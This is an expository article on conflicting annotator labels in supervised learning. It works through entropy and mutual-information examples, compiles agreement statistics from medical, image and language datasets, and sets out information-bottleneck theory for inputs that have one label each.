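# Conflicting labels for the same input, and what they do to learning and to information measurements

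## Inputs, labels and the assumption of one label per input

Supervised learning is a type of machine learning in which a computer program, called a model, learns from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a medical scan, with a label, such as "disease" or "no disease". A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels, in the hope that it will also predict well on new inputs. An annotator is any person or system that assigns a label to an input. Most labels come from people, such as students, online crowd workers and doctors making diagnoses, but some come from other programs.

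A dataset contains conflicting labels when it gives the same input two or more different labels. For example, three doctors may read the same scan and name different diseases, and the dataset may keep all three answers. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that this never happens, and so do many of the measurements that researchers make on models. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement as noise to remove by aggregation, for instance by keeping only the majority's answer.

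### Hard labels, soft labels and label distributions

A hard label names a single class. Software usually stores it as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the named class and a 0 for every other class. A soft label gives each class a probability, such as 0.8 for disease and 0.2 for no disease. It serves as a training target, and its probabilities can come from vote shares, an annotator's stated confidence, another model or a fixed rule.

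A label distribution, by contrast, describes how annotators label an input. It gives the probability that an annotator picked at random from a stated group would choose each label. If four of the five doctors in a clinic see disease in a scan, the clinic's label distribution for that scan is 0.8 for disease and 0.2 for no disease, regardless of the target a programmer later chooses for the model.

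Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe a label that is a distribution over possible class probabilities. Such a label can record how much doubt remains about a soft label. Four votes out of five and 400 out of 500 both give a soft label of 0.8, but the larger vote leaves much less doubt about that value. A single expert can also be unsure, as when a doctor gives a differential diagnosis, which lists several conditions that might explain the findings. Stutz, Webster and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, point out that one such list already expresses one expert's uncertainty and that disagreement between experts adds to it, but standard evaluation ignores both.

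### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Write X for the input, Y for the label and p for a probability. The entropy of the label is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the classes, and a class with probability zero adds nothing. This is the uncertainty of someone who must guess the label without seeing the input. It is 0 when one class is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely.

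Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who does see the input:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

The inner sum is the entropy of the label distribution for one input x. The outer sum averages those entropies over the inputs, with more weight on the common ones. Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities, the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label:

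I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is never negative and never larger than H(Y).

Suppose five doctors each read the same four scans, A to D. X is one of the scans, all equally likely, and Y is the verdict on that scan from one of the doctors, picked at random.

| Scan | Votes for disease | Probability of "disease" | Entropy of the verdict (bits) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | disease |
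| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.722 | disease |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.722 | no disease |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0 | no disease |

Ten of the twenty votes are for disease, so without the scan both verdicts are equally likely and H(Y) = 1 bit. Scans A and D leave no uncertainty. Scans B and C each leave −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. The average over the four scans is H(Y|X) = (0 + 0.722 + 0.722 + 0)/4 = 0.361 bits, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.361 = 0.639 bits.

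Now suppose that whoever prepares the data replaces the votes with the majority label. Two scans are labelled disease and two no disease, so H(Y) is still 1 bit. But each scan now has exactly one label, so H(Y|X) falls to 0 and I(X;Y) rises to 1 bit. This overstates the true figure by 0.361 bits, more than half its value. The overstatement equals the lost conditional entropy here because the votes are symmetrical and H(Y) stays the same. If the votes were not symmetrical, H(Y) would change too. The 1 bit measures how much a scan reveals about what most of these five doctors think, not how well it predicts what a doctor will say.

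### The consistent-label assumption and its two readings

Let a dataset consist of N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). The consistent-label assumption is that for any two positions i and j in the dataset,

if xᵢ = xⱼ, then yᵢ = yⱼ.

The assumption of one label per input means that identical inputs always have identical labels, so the label is a function of the input. Within the dataset, this is equivalent to H(Y|X) = 0, which makes I(X;Y) equal to H(Y). Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, states the assumption in this form and uses it in a proof about the information bottleneck, the problem of finding a representation that keeps much information about the label and little about the input.

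*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) describes two ways the assumption of one label per input can hold. First, the label may be a function of the input under the process that generates the data. For example, if the inputs are whole numbers and the label records whether the number is even, further annotation will produce no conflicts except by mistake. Second, each input may occur only once in the data, so there are no equal inputs whose labels could conflict.

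The four scans show how little the second case establishes. Suppose the hospital pays for one reading per scan, each by a doctor picked at random from the five. The dataset has four rows and no repeats, so its H(Y|X) is 0 whatever the doctors write. With probability 0.68, the verdicts on B and C differ, the labels split two and two, and the estimate of I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Otherwise the labels split three to one and the estimate is 0.811 bits. Both estimates are above the true value of 0.639 bits. More scans would not help, because even a million different scans with one reading each give a conditional entropy of exactly zero. This is the extreme case of a bias that affects any estimate from few labels per input.

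Kolchinsky and colleagues accept that human labellers may disagree about a class, but they believe that many, if not most, real classification problems are deterministic. Their evidence for real datasets is largely that each input occurs only once. That is a result of how people collect data, and it doesn't show whether a second annotator would have given the same label.

The consistent-label assumption is different from the belief that every input has one true label, which Gruber and colleagues list among the standard premises of data collection. Two tired annotators can type different answers to the same sum, which breaks the assumption even though the sum has one true answer. A dataset with one opinion per post on whether the post is offensive satisfies the assumption, even though not every post has one true label.

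The usual format of training data makes it easy to overlook the assumption that an input leaves no uncertainty about its label. *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (2022) argues that both ordinary annotation and hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, push a model towards treating this uncertainty as zero. One of its examples is a handwritten digit that is officially labelled 1 but looks like a 2.

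Kudo gives the case of several doctors diagnosing the same subject as an exception to the assumption, and lists the CIFAR image collections and ImageNet as datasets that satisfy it. But ImageNet, a standard benchmark with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, does not satisfy it. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared images pixel by pixel and found 5,836 training images in groups of two to four exact duplicates. Most of these groups contain different labels. In the validation set, which researchers use to score models, they found another 29 pairs, each with two different labels.

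These conflicting labels barely affect a measurement that uses the training set as it is. A group of four images with four labels leaves at most 2 bits of uncertainty, and fewer than 0.6 per cent of the images belong to any group, so H(Y|X) in the training data is below 0.012 bits. By comparison, H(Y) is close to log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. ImageNet strictly violates the assumption of one label per input, and the assumption holds for practical purposes only because so few of the images repeat.

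The duplicates are a poor test of what happens when ImageNet images receive two labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined 797 validation images that recur exactly in the training set and found that every one had a different label there. It inferred that the builders had removed duplicates within each class but not across classes, which would have eliminated most pairs with matching labels before the study. Of the 331 training copies that the study could check against a list of all acceptable labels, 219 (66.2 per cent) carried a label that was also correct.

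The formal condition also applies only to inputs that are exactly equal. Kisel and colleagues show a validation image labeled "computer mouse" and a slightly altered copy in the training set labeled "mousetrap". A person would see one picture with two names, but under the definition they are two different inputs, so their labels don't violate the condition.

### Ambiguity, annotation error and label noise

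One cause of conflicting labels is ambiguity, where the input or the definition of the classes leaves the answer open and even careful annotators disagree. ImageNet has both kinds. The expert whom Kisel and colleagues engaged to relabel several weasel-like species judged 30 per cent of the validation images in the "mink" class ambiguous because the animal was too blurred, distant or well hidden to identify. The classes "laptop" and "notebook" overlap by definition, so a sharper photograph would not resolve the disagreement.

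An annotation error is a label that its annotator would withdraw after checking it, or that better evidence shows to be wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) mentions sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the labelling interface as typical causes. The same expert found only one black-footed ferret in the validation images of the class "black-footed ferret", and most of the rest were domestic ferrets.

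Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, gave annotators a procedure for withdrawing their labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 label-and-reason pairs. Removing the rejected pairs raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So some of the disagreement was error but much of it was not, though the researchers drew the 500 sentence pairs from a pool they knew to be contentious.

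One of those items shows that the result of even this test depends on who applies it. The first sentence says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "false" and later rejected that answer, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

In modelling, "label noise" means that recorded labels differ at random from a correct label, which is assumed to exist. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) note that research on label noise often assumes that labels flip at random, or with a probability that depends only on the class. They propose a more detailed account, in which a recorded label reflects the item's true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary slips. In a second version, each annotator has their own true label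 for the item. If one annotator always finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, neither has made an error by their own standard.

Conditional entropy does not distinguish label noise from overlapping classes. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives these as two reasons why a label may not be a function of the input, and adds that the distinction does not matter for learning, which depends on the probability of the label given the input. The lone dissent on scan B might come from a borderline shadow or from a doctor who clicked the wrong button, but it adds the same amount to the 0.361 bits in both cases. The cause does matter when deciding what to do next, because a second look can correct a wrong click but not resolve a borderline shadow.

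### Whose labels, under which instructions, from what evidence

A label distribution is defined only for a stated group of annotators. The vote shares above are exact for the five doctors, but only a rough estimate for all radiologists in a country. The choice of group can also change the distribution. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite earlier findings that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

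The instructions given to annotators matter at least as much. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, another applied detailed written guidelines, and the control group received only a short definition of hate speech. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 93.7 per cent of posts in the guideline group, 73.9 per cent in the personal-opinion group and 72.5 per cent in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. Because the posts were the same and the annotators were assigned at random, the guidelines produced the difference. A conditional entropy would measure the spread of opinion about hatefulness in the personal-opinion group, but in the guideline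 group it would measure how uniformly people apply the guidelines, which they can do even if the guidelines are wrong.

Correct labels can also conflict when the input omits some of the evidence relevant to the label. *Statistical Learning Theory* illustrates overlapping classes by predicting a person's gender from their height. Some people who are 1.80 metres tall are men and some are women, so the input "1.80" has conflicting labels even though nobody has made a mistake and no two annotators have disagreed about the same person. Adding a second measurement to the input would resolve part of the conflict. Similarly, a doctor who has examined a patient may give a firm diagnosis that the scan alone cannot support. If the dataset keeps only the scan, two patients with indistinguishable scans can have different but correct labels.

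## Where conflicting labels come from and how common they are

A dataset with one label per input can't show how often annotators would disagree, so researchers have to give several annotators the same inputs. They have done this for skin photographs, brain recordings, everyday pictures, pairs of sentences and online comments. The results range from about 95 per cent of annotators choosing the same class for a typical picture to three specialists naming three different diseases for the same input. Comparing such results requires a measure that accounts for the agreement expected by chance.

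### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of annotator pairs who gave an input the same label. It flatters tasks with few classes, because two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and negative for anything worse.

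Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators. In the earlier example with four scans, the five doctors form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on scans A and D. On scan B, the four doctors who see disease form six agreeing pairs, and scan C also has six. Average observed agreement is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.8. Half of all the votes are for disease, so two votes drawn at random match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

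Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and it calculates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each class. Suppose two doctors read 100 scans. Both see disease in 2 scans, both see none in 90, and each sees disease in 4 scans where the other does not. They agree on 92 per cent of the scans, but each reports disease in only 6 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 and kappa is 0.29. Kappa can therefore be low even when few labels conflict, if one class is rare, so it helps to see the raw agreement as well.

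### How often annotators disagree

Dermatology has some of the highest rates of disagreement, partly because the list of possible diagnoses is so long. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied 2,500 remote consultations at Stanford Health Care. For each case, three US board-certified dermatologists independently diagnosed the condition from up to six photographs and a medical history, and the researchers matched their diagnoses to a list of 419 conditions. They counted a case as complete disagreement if each dermatologist gave a different leading diagnosis.

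The published figures for how often that happened are inconsistent, so "about three in ten" is a safer summary than "four in ten". One supplementary table puts complete disagreement at 40.7 per cent of the cases photographed in a clinic, but the patient counts beside the percentages give 284 out of 1,311, or 22 per cent. Another table prints 39.2 per cent beside a count of 459 cases out of 1,447, which is 32 per cent. The researchers had deliberately included fewer cases of common conditions such as eczema and then reweighted their results, which might explain some of the mismatch in the first table but not the mismatch in the second, where the three printed percentages add up to 124. The second table's figures for photographs taken by patients are consistent, with complete disagreement in 145 of 539 cases, or 27 per cent.

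Annotators can still disagree often when they have fewer classes and a written guideline. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, collected 1,018 photographs that patients had taken of the toilet to show whether their bowel was clean enough for a procedure. A surgical resident, a faculty surgeon and a medical graduate student classified each photograph as more medication needed, more water needed, or ready. All three agreed on 480 photographs (47 per cent), only two agreed on 536, and all three differed on 2. When only two agree, one of the three pairs of labels matches, so the average pairwise agreement is (480 + 536/3)/1,018 = 0.65. Fleiss' kappa was 0.443, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.37.

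The choice of classes can change measured agreement a great deal. In *Building an Open Source Classifier for the Neonatal EEG Background*, Montazeri, Pinchefsky and colleagues (2021) had two neurologists grade 13,200 five-minute stretches of EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from 27 newborns who had suffered a lack of oxygen at birth. The seven grades ran from normal activity to almost none. Cohen's kappa was 0.41. When the researchers merged the three mildest grades, which all point to a good recovery, kappa rose to 0.60 with the same judgements, because the merger removed a distinction on which the neurologists often differed and which mattered little for monitoring. Merging doesn't always raise kappa this much, because chance agreement also rises when there are fewer classes. When Kim and colleagues merged their two "not ready" classes, kappa went from 0.443 to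 0.446.

Two other EEG studies concern status epilepticus, a prolonged state of seizure. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters applied a published checklist to 469 recordings and disagreed on 107. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* used five reviewers. Because 487 of its 604 recordings showed no epileptic activity, it reports Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that works better than kappa when one class dominates. Its agreement figures leave out the most contested recordings, those without a majority verdict.

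Few large medical datasets include the experts' individual votes. The seizure dataset of the Brain Data Science Platform does, and it has 6,095 EEG recordings from 2,711 patients and 71,982 ten-second segments. The dataset was not public when its owners offered it to competition entrants, but the labelled samples in the competition files included the experts' votes.

Outside medicine, the best-known dataset of this type is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. It covers 10,000 small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "ship". According to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (Yu, 2021), the dataset's builders collected 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph, and removed annotators who did badly on attention checks. On average, the most popular class received 95.44 per cent of a photograph's votes, so the average entropy of the votes must be between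 0.09 and 0.41 bits per photograph. It would be 0.09 if all the dissent came from photographs whose votes were split evenly between two classes, and 0.41 if every photograph had the same small amount of dissent, spread evenly over the other nine classes. Both values are small compared with the 3.32 bits for votes spread evenly over all ten classes.

Yu also describes a version of the LabelMe collection in which online workers sorted 2,688 outdoor scenes into eight categories. Each picture has only about 2.5 labels on average, and the workers' average accuracy was 69.2 per cent. So labels for photographs of everyday things are not always nearly unanimous.

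Language tasks produce more disagreement. In natural language inference, the task Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied, annotators judge whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) collected five judgements on each of 225 sentence pairs, and all five annotators agreed on 105 of them. The average entropy of the votes was 0.47 bits. All the pairs had the label "left open" in an older dataset, so the sample is not typical of the task.

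Annotators also often disagree when they rate or compare answers for chatbot training data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* reports a crowdsourcing study of emotion labels in which annotators on average matched the majority label less than half the time.

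The labels people give offensive language depend heavily on the instructions, as the experiment with 200 Twitter posts showed. The number of annotators also varies. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) found that some comments in the Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million online comments had 3 annotators and others had as many as 4,936. Jigsaw keeps the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, whereas HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts with three annotators each, uses the majority's answer as its final label.

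| Material | Annotators per input | Inputs | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs taken in clinics | 3 | 1,447 | 45% unanimous | not given | Rikhye and colleagues |
| Skin photographs taken by patients | 3 | 539 | 46% unanimous | not given | Rikhye and colleagues |
| Bowel-preparation photographs | 3 | 1,018 | 47% unanimous | Fleiss' κ 0.44 | Kim and colleagues |
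| Newborn EEG, seven grades | 2 | 13,200 | not given | Cohen's κ 0.41 | Montazeri and colleagues |
| Newborn EEG, five grades | 2 | 13,200 | not given | Cohen's κ 0.60 | Montazeri and colleagues |
| EEG, Salzburg checklist | 2 | 469 | 77% unanimous | κ 0.55 | *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria* |
| EEG, status epilepticus | 5 | 572 | 70.5% agreement | AC1 0.67 | *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence* |
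| Sentence pairs | 5 | 225 | 47% unanimous | not given | Riedler and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | about 51 | 10,000 | 95.4% average top vote share | not given | Yu |

Unanimity rates are comparable only between panels of the same size. If 80 per cent of annotators would give an input one label and 20 per cent another, three annotators picked at random will be unanimous 52 per cent of the time, but five will be unanimous only 33 per cent of the time. The 47 per cent for sentence pairs came from larger panels than the 47 per cent for bowel photographs, so it indicates more agreement.

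### Why annotators disagree

Often the input lacks the evidence needed to determine the right label. Rikhye and colleagues point out that an unsure dermatologist would normally examine the patient, ask questions or take a biopsy, but their panel could do none of these. People who prepare data can also remove evidence that the annotators used. The experts who labelled ten-second EEG segments for the Brain Data Science Platform could also look at 20 seconds on either side and a ten-minute summary of the signal's frequencies. A model that receives only the central ten seconds has less evidence than they had.

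Giving annotators more evidence does not always make them agree more. Riedler and colleagues took their sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, where the first sentence of each pair was originally a photo caption. They replaced the caption with the photograph and asked the same five people again. Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 items but rose for 85, and average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A photograph can settle what a caption left out, but it also contains details that people interpret differently. Replacing the caption also removed its wording, so the test did more than add evidence.

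Unclear class boundaries also cause conflicting labels. On the newborn EEG scale, one boundary depends on whether the quiet gaps between bursts of activity last longer than six seconds, and another on whether the voltage in those gaps reaches 25 microvolts. A five-minute stretch whose gaps last between five and seven seconds has no obvious grade. Montazeri and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary because they come from consensus statements, not from data or physiology. A third of the 107 disagreements with the Salzburg checklist involved the criterion for rhythmic slow waves. Typically, one rater saw a fluctuating rhythm where the other saw irregular activity, and this difference was enough to change the verdict to "possible status epilepticus".

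Labels also conflict when classes overlap. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a scheme for sorting sentences from commercial documents by the advantage they offer a buyer, such as lower cost, a better reputation or greater safety. Experts had designed it to give each sentence one category, but they kept disagreeing. The researchers then replaced the single choice with nine yes-or-no questions, three for each category. Among the sentences that fitted any category, nearly half fitted more than one. An annotator who must pick a single category for such a sentence has to leave out another that fits, and two careful annotators may choose differently. A few of the nine questions produced most of the split votes, so the designers can see which definitions to rewrite.

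Annotators may understand the classes in the same way but apply different thresholds. One of the two neurologists who graded the newborn EEG gave consistently lower grades than the other. They also disagreed about which stretches could be graded, with one rejecting 384 and the other 1,313. *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome* describes a similar pattern among three specialists who classified 1,350 events in the EEGs of healthy people and patients with a severe form of epilepsy. The most common mismatch was that one specialist named a waveform and another marked nothing, which suggests that they tolerated different amounts of deviation from the textbook shape. Because differences in thresholds are consistent, someone who knows an annotator's habits can predict them and partly correct for them.

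Slips differ from other conflicting labels because nothing about the classes or the annotator would justify them. Arhin and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a kayak labeled "dolphin". They contrast it with offensive language, where a phrase may be an insult in one setting and harmless in another, because the setting doesn't change whether an object is a kayak. In the chatbot data, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure annotation error.

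Finally, annotators contradict themselves. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators reviewed their own label-and-reason pairs, they withdrew about one in nine. A more direct test is to have people label the same inputs again once they have had time to forget their first answers. Arhin and colleagues had three annotators do this after at least a week, and medical researchers have collected repeated readings of the sacroiliac joints, at the base of the spine.

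Second readings by the same person provide a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer at random on one reading in ten. Two readings by the same person then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and so do single readings by two people with the same usual answer. Only disagreement above 18 per cent must be explained by a difference of opinion. Most datasets have no second readings, so they can't be used to estimate this baseline.

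### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about what these conflicts mean. The traditional view is that each input has one correct label and the conflicts are noise, which better training or a majority vote can reduce. This view fits best where later evidence, such as a biopsy or the course of the disease, can show who was right.

The opposing view is that much of the disagreement is information about the input or the people judging it. Barbara Plank named it "human label variation" in 2022, and *What Majority Labels Hide* summarises her point that the variation affects how people collect data, train models and evaluate them. Cabitza and colleagues go further with what they call perspectivism. In its weak version, researchers collect labels from many annotators but may combine them into one, while in the strong version they keep all the labels through training and evaluation.

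Cabitza and colleagues extend this argument to medicine. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none of them matched the majority on more than 89 per cent. They also cite work on identifying Parkinson's disease in which experts disagreed on more than half the cases and group discussion did not fully resolve the differences. These findings show that a majority label can represent its annotators poorly, but they don't show that the patients had no definite disease or that the dissenters had seen something real.

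In the bowel photograph study, the reference label was the majority vote. The graduate student's labels agreed with it most (0.987), followed by the resident's (0.888) and the faculty surgeon's (0.754). The surgeon may have been careless or may have been right more often than the other two, and agreement with the majority can't show which.

The case that disagreement carries information is stronger for language. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about inference persists as more ratings come in, but random error would persist too. Annotators who slipped one time in ten would keep producing 10 per cent dissent, however many of them there were. Patterns in the disagreement are better evidence. Chew and colleagues analysed inference data in which annotators had also judged one another's labels. Some annotators were persistently stricter than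 others, and acceptance depended on who was judging whom, which random slips would not produce. Riedler and colleagues' annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed, rating their confidence at 4.67 out of 6 on average for sentence pairs that split three to two, against 5.39 for unanimous pairs.

In medicine, the most useful test of the two views uses cases where experts disagree and a biopsy has settled the answer. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs, and found 823 images that every type got wrong. Errors spread randomly across the images would have produced about three such images at most. Without seeing the reference labels, six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that the networks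 had all classified correctly.

| | Images all networks got right | Images all networks got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' diagnoses that matched the reference label | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the reference label (Cohen's κ) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the six dermatologists (Fleiss' κ) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

Few of the difficult images seem to have wrong reference labels, although mislabelled images would collect among those that every network "gets wrong". The researchers could trace the source of the labels for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of them. The experts often could not see the correct diagnosis in the photographs. Their majority diagnosis was wrong for all 14 of the difficult basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer) in the comparison, and right for only 31 of 58 melanomas. A model trained to reproduce their votes would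 learn to miss many of these cancers.

This supports the traditional view about which answer is correct, but not its usual assumption that experts make independent errors around the truth. If they did, they would agree with the truth more than with one another. That happened on the easier images, but on the difficult ones the dermatologists agreed with one another noticeably more than with the reference label. The comparison is rough because the two kappas are calculated differently, but it suggests that some lesions look like a different disease and mislead everyone in the same direction. Such an error would remain if more dermatologists were added. It would also remain under an adjudicated reference standard, in which experts discuss a case until they settle on a label, if they still had only the photograph.

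Cino and colleagues describe the difficult images as intrinsically ambiguous, though the ambiguity is in the photographs rather than the disease. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because the photographs were blurred or otherwise inadequate. The researchers also chose the images for their difficulty, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of ordinary disagreement in dermatology comes from ambiguous photographs.

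When a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, the evidence favours using the biopsy result as the correct label. Disagreement among the experts is still a useful warning that the photograph may not be enough, since they also agreed less on the images they got wrong. Biopsy results are also imperfect, because pathologists disagree about tissue, as in the Gleason grading of prostate cancer.

For offensiveness and for preferences between chatbot answers, no test could establish a correct label even in principle, and the label is supposed to record the opinions of a stated group. The evidence there favours treating disagreement as real differences in opinion, apart from a minority of plain errors. Natural language inference lies in between, since annotators withdraw some of their labels on review and confidently defend others. Gruber and colleagues argue more generally that variation in labels can contain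 both error and real differences in judgement, in shares that depend on the task.

Neither view fits the grading of newborn EEG very well. Babies whose grades stay poor tend to have worse long-term outcomes, so the scale measures something real. But an outcome years later can't show which of the seven grades was right for a particular five minutes of EEG. Part of the disagreement also comes from one neurologist's habit of giving lower grades than the other, which has nothing to do with the baby's condition.

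## The information bottleneck when every input has one label

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck problem in 1999. The goal is to find a representation of the input that keeps much information about the label and little about the input itself. Researchers have used it to cluster documents, to train neural networks and to explain why networks predict well on inputs they have never seen. The solution depends on whether inputs have one label or several. If every input has exactly one label, the problem has an exact solution that fits on one line, and that solution undermines several of these uses.

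### The chain, the problem and the plane

A neural network computes its prediction in successive stages called layers, and the layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. A representation T can be the activity of one hidden layer, or anything else that a model computes from the input X and uses to predict the label Y. The computation may include random noise, but T depends on the label only through the input. Information theorists write this condition as a chain:

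Y – X – T

Once X is known, T adds nothing about Y. By the data-processing inequality, I(Y;T) therefore can't be larger than I(X;T) or I(X;Y), because processing an input creates no new information about its label.

The bottleneck problem sets a limit r on the retained input information and looks for the best label information within it:

F(r) = max I(Y;T) subject to I(X;T) ≤ r

The graph of F is the bottleneck curve. Researchers draw it on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;T) on the vertical axis. The curve never falls or gets steeper as r grows.

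If each of the four scans has only its majority label, A and B are "disease" and C and D are "no disease". The scans are equally likely, so H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit.

| What T records | I(X;T) in bits | I(Y;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same value) | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the scan is A | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| The majority label | 1 | 1 |
| The scan itself | 2 | 1 |

The second representation is wasteful because it separates A from B, which have the same label. The last one keeps a full bit of information that doesn't help predict the label.

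In practice, researchers usually replace the limit r with a price. They look for the T that maximises

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)

where β is a number from 0 to 1. A higher β makes each retained bit of input information more expensive. Above 1, nothing beats a constant representation, since I(Y;T) never exceeds I(X;T). The usual plan is to vary β from 0 to 1 and collect the whole curve point by point. This works if the curve bends smoothly, because the best point for a given β is the one where the slope of the curve equals β. (Some papers attach β to the label term instead, which replaces β by 1/β.)

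Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that no efficient algorithm can compute the curve, or even closely approximate it, for every distribution unless P = NP. They list only a few cases with exact formulas, including the case where each input has one label. In the hard cases they constructed, each input has two equally likely labels.

### Why ordinary training raises label information

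Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|t), where q(y|t) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label y when its representation is t. Kolchinsky and colleagues split this loss into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual label frequencies for each value of T and the probabilities that the model assigns. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|T). Since I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), it follows that

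I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The data fix H(Y), so every reduction in the loss raises a lower bound on the label information in T. If a model gives probability 0.9 to the correct majority label of each of the four scans, its loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits, and T must contain at least 0.848 bits about the label. T may contain the full bit, in which case the hidden layer separates the two classes perfectly and the loss comes entirely from the model giving the correct labels probabilities below 1.

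The split holds only if T is the last hidden layer or the steps from T to that layer are deterministic. All the quantities describe the training data. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not penalize retaining information about the input, so it corresponds to β = 0.

### A curve with one corner

Suppose now that Y = f(X), so that the input determines the label. Then two upper limits apply to every representation: I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T) and I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y). Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the curve reaches both:

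F(r) = min{r, H(Y)}

It rises at slope 1 until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat.

The proof uses a crude representation, T_α, which copies the label with probability α and otherwise outputs 0. Since f determines the label from the input, Y – X – T_α is a Markov chain, and the data-processing inequality gives I(Y;T_α) ≤ I(X;T_α). T_α can also be computed from the label alone, so X – Y – T_α is a Markov chain too, which gives I(X;T_α) ≤ I(Y;T_α). The two quantities are therefore equal, and T_α lies on the diagonal. As α goes from 0 to 1, their common value increases continuously from 0 to H(Y), so T_α covers the whole rising part of the curve. (If 0 is not one of the classes, the common value is exactly αH(Y).) To the right of the corner, the curve can neither fall nor rise above H(Y), so it is flat.

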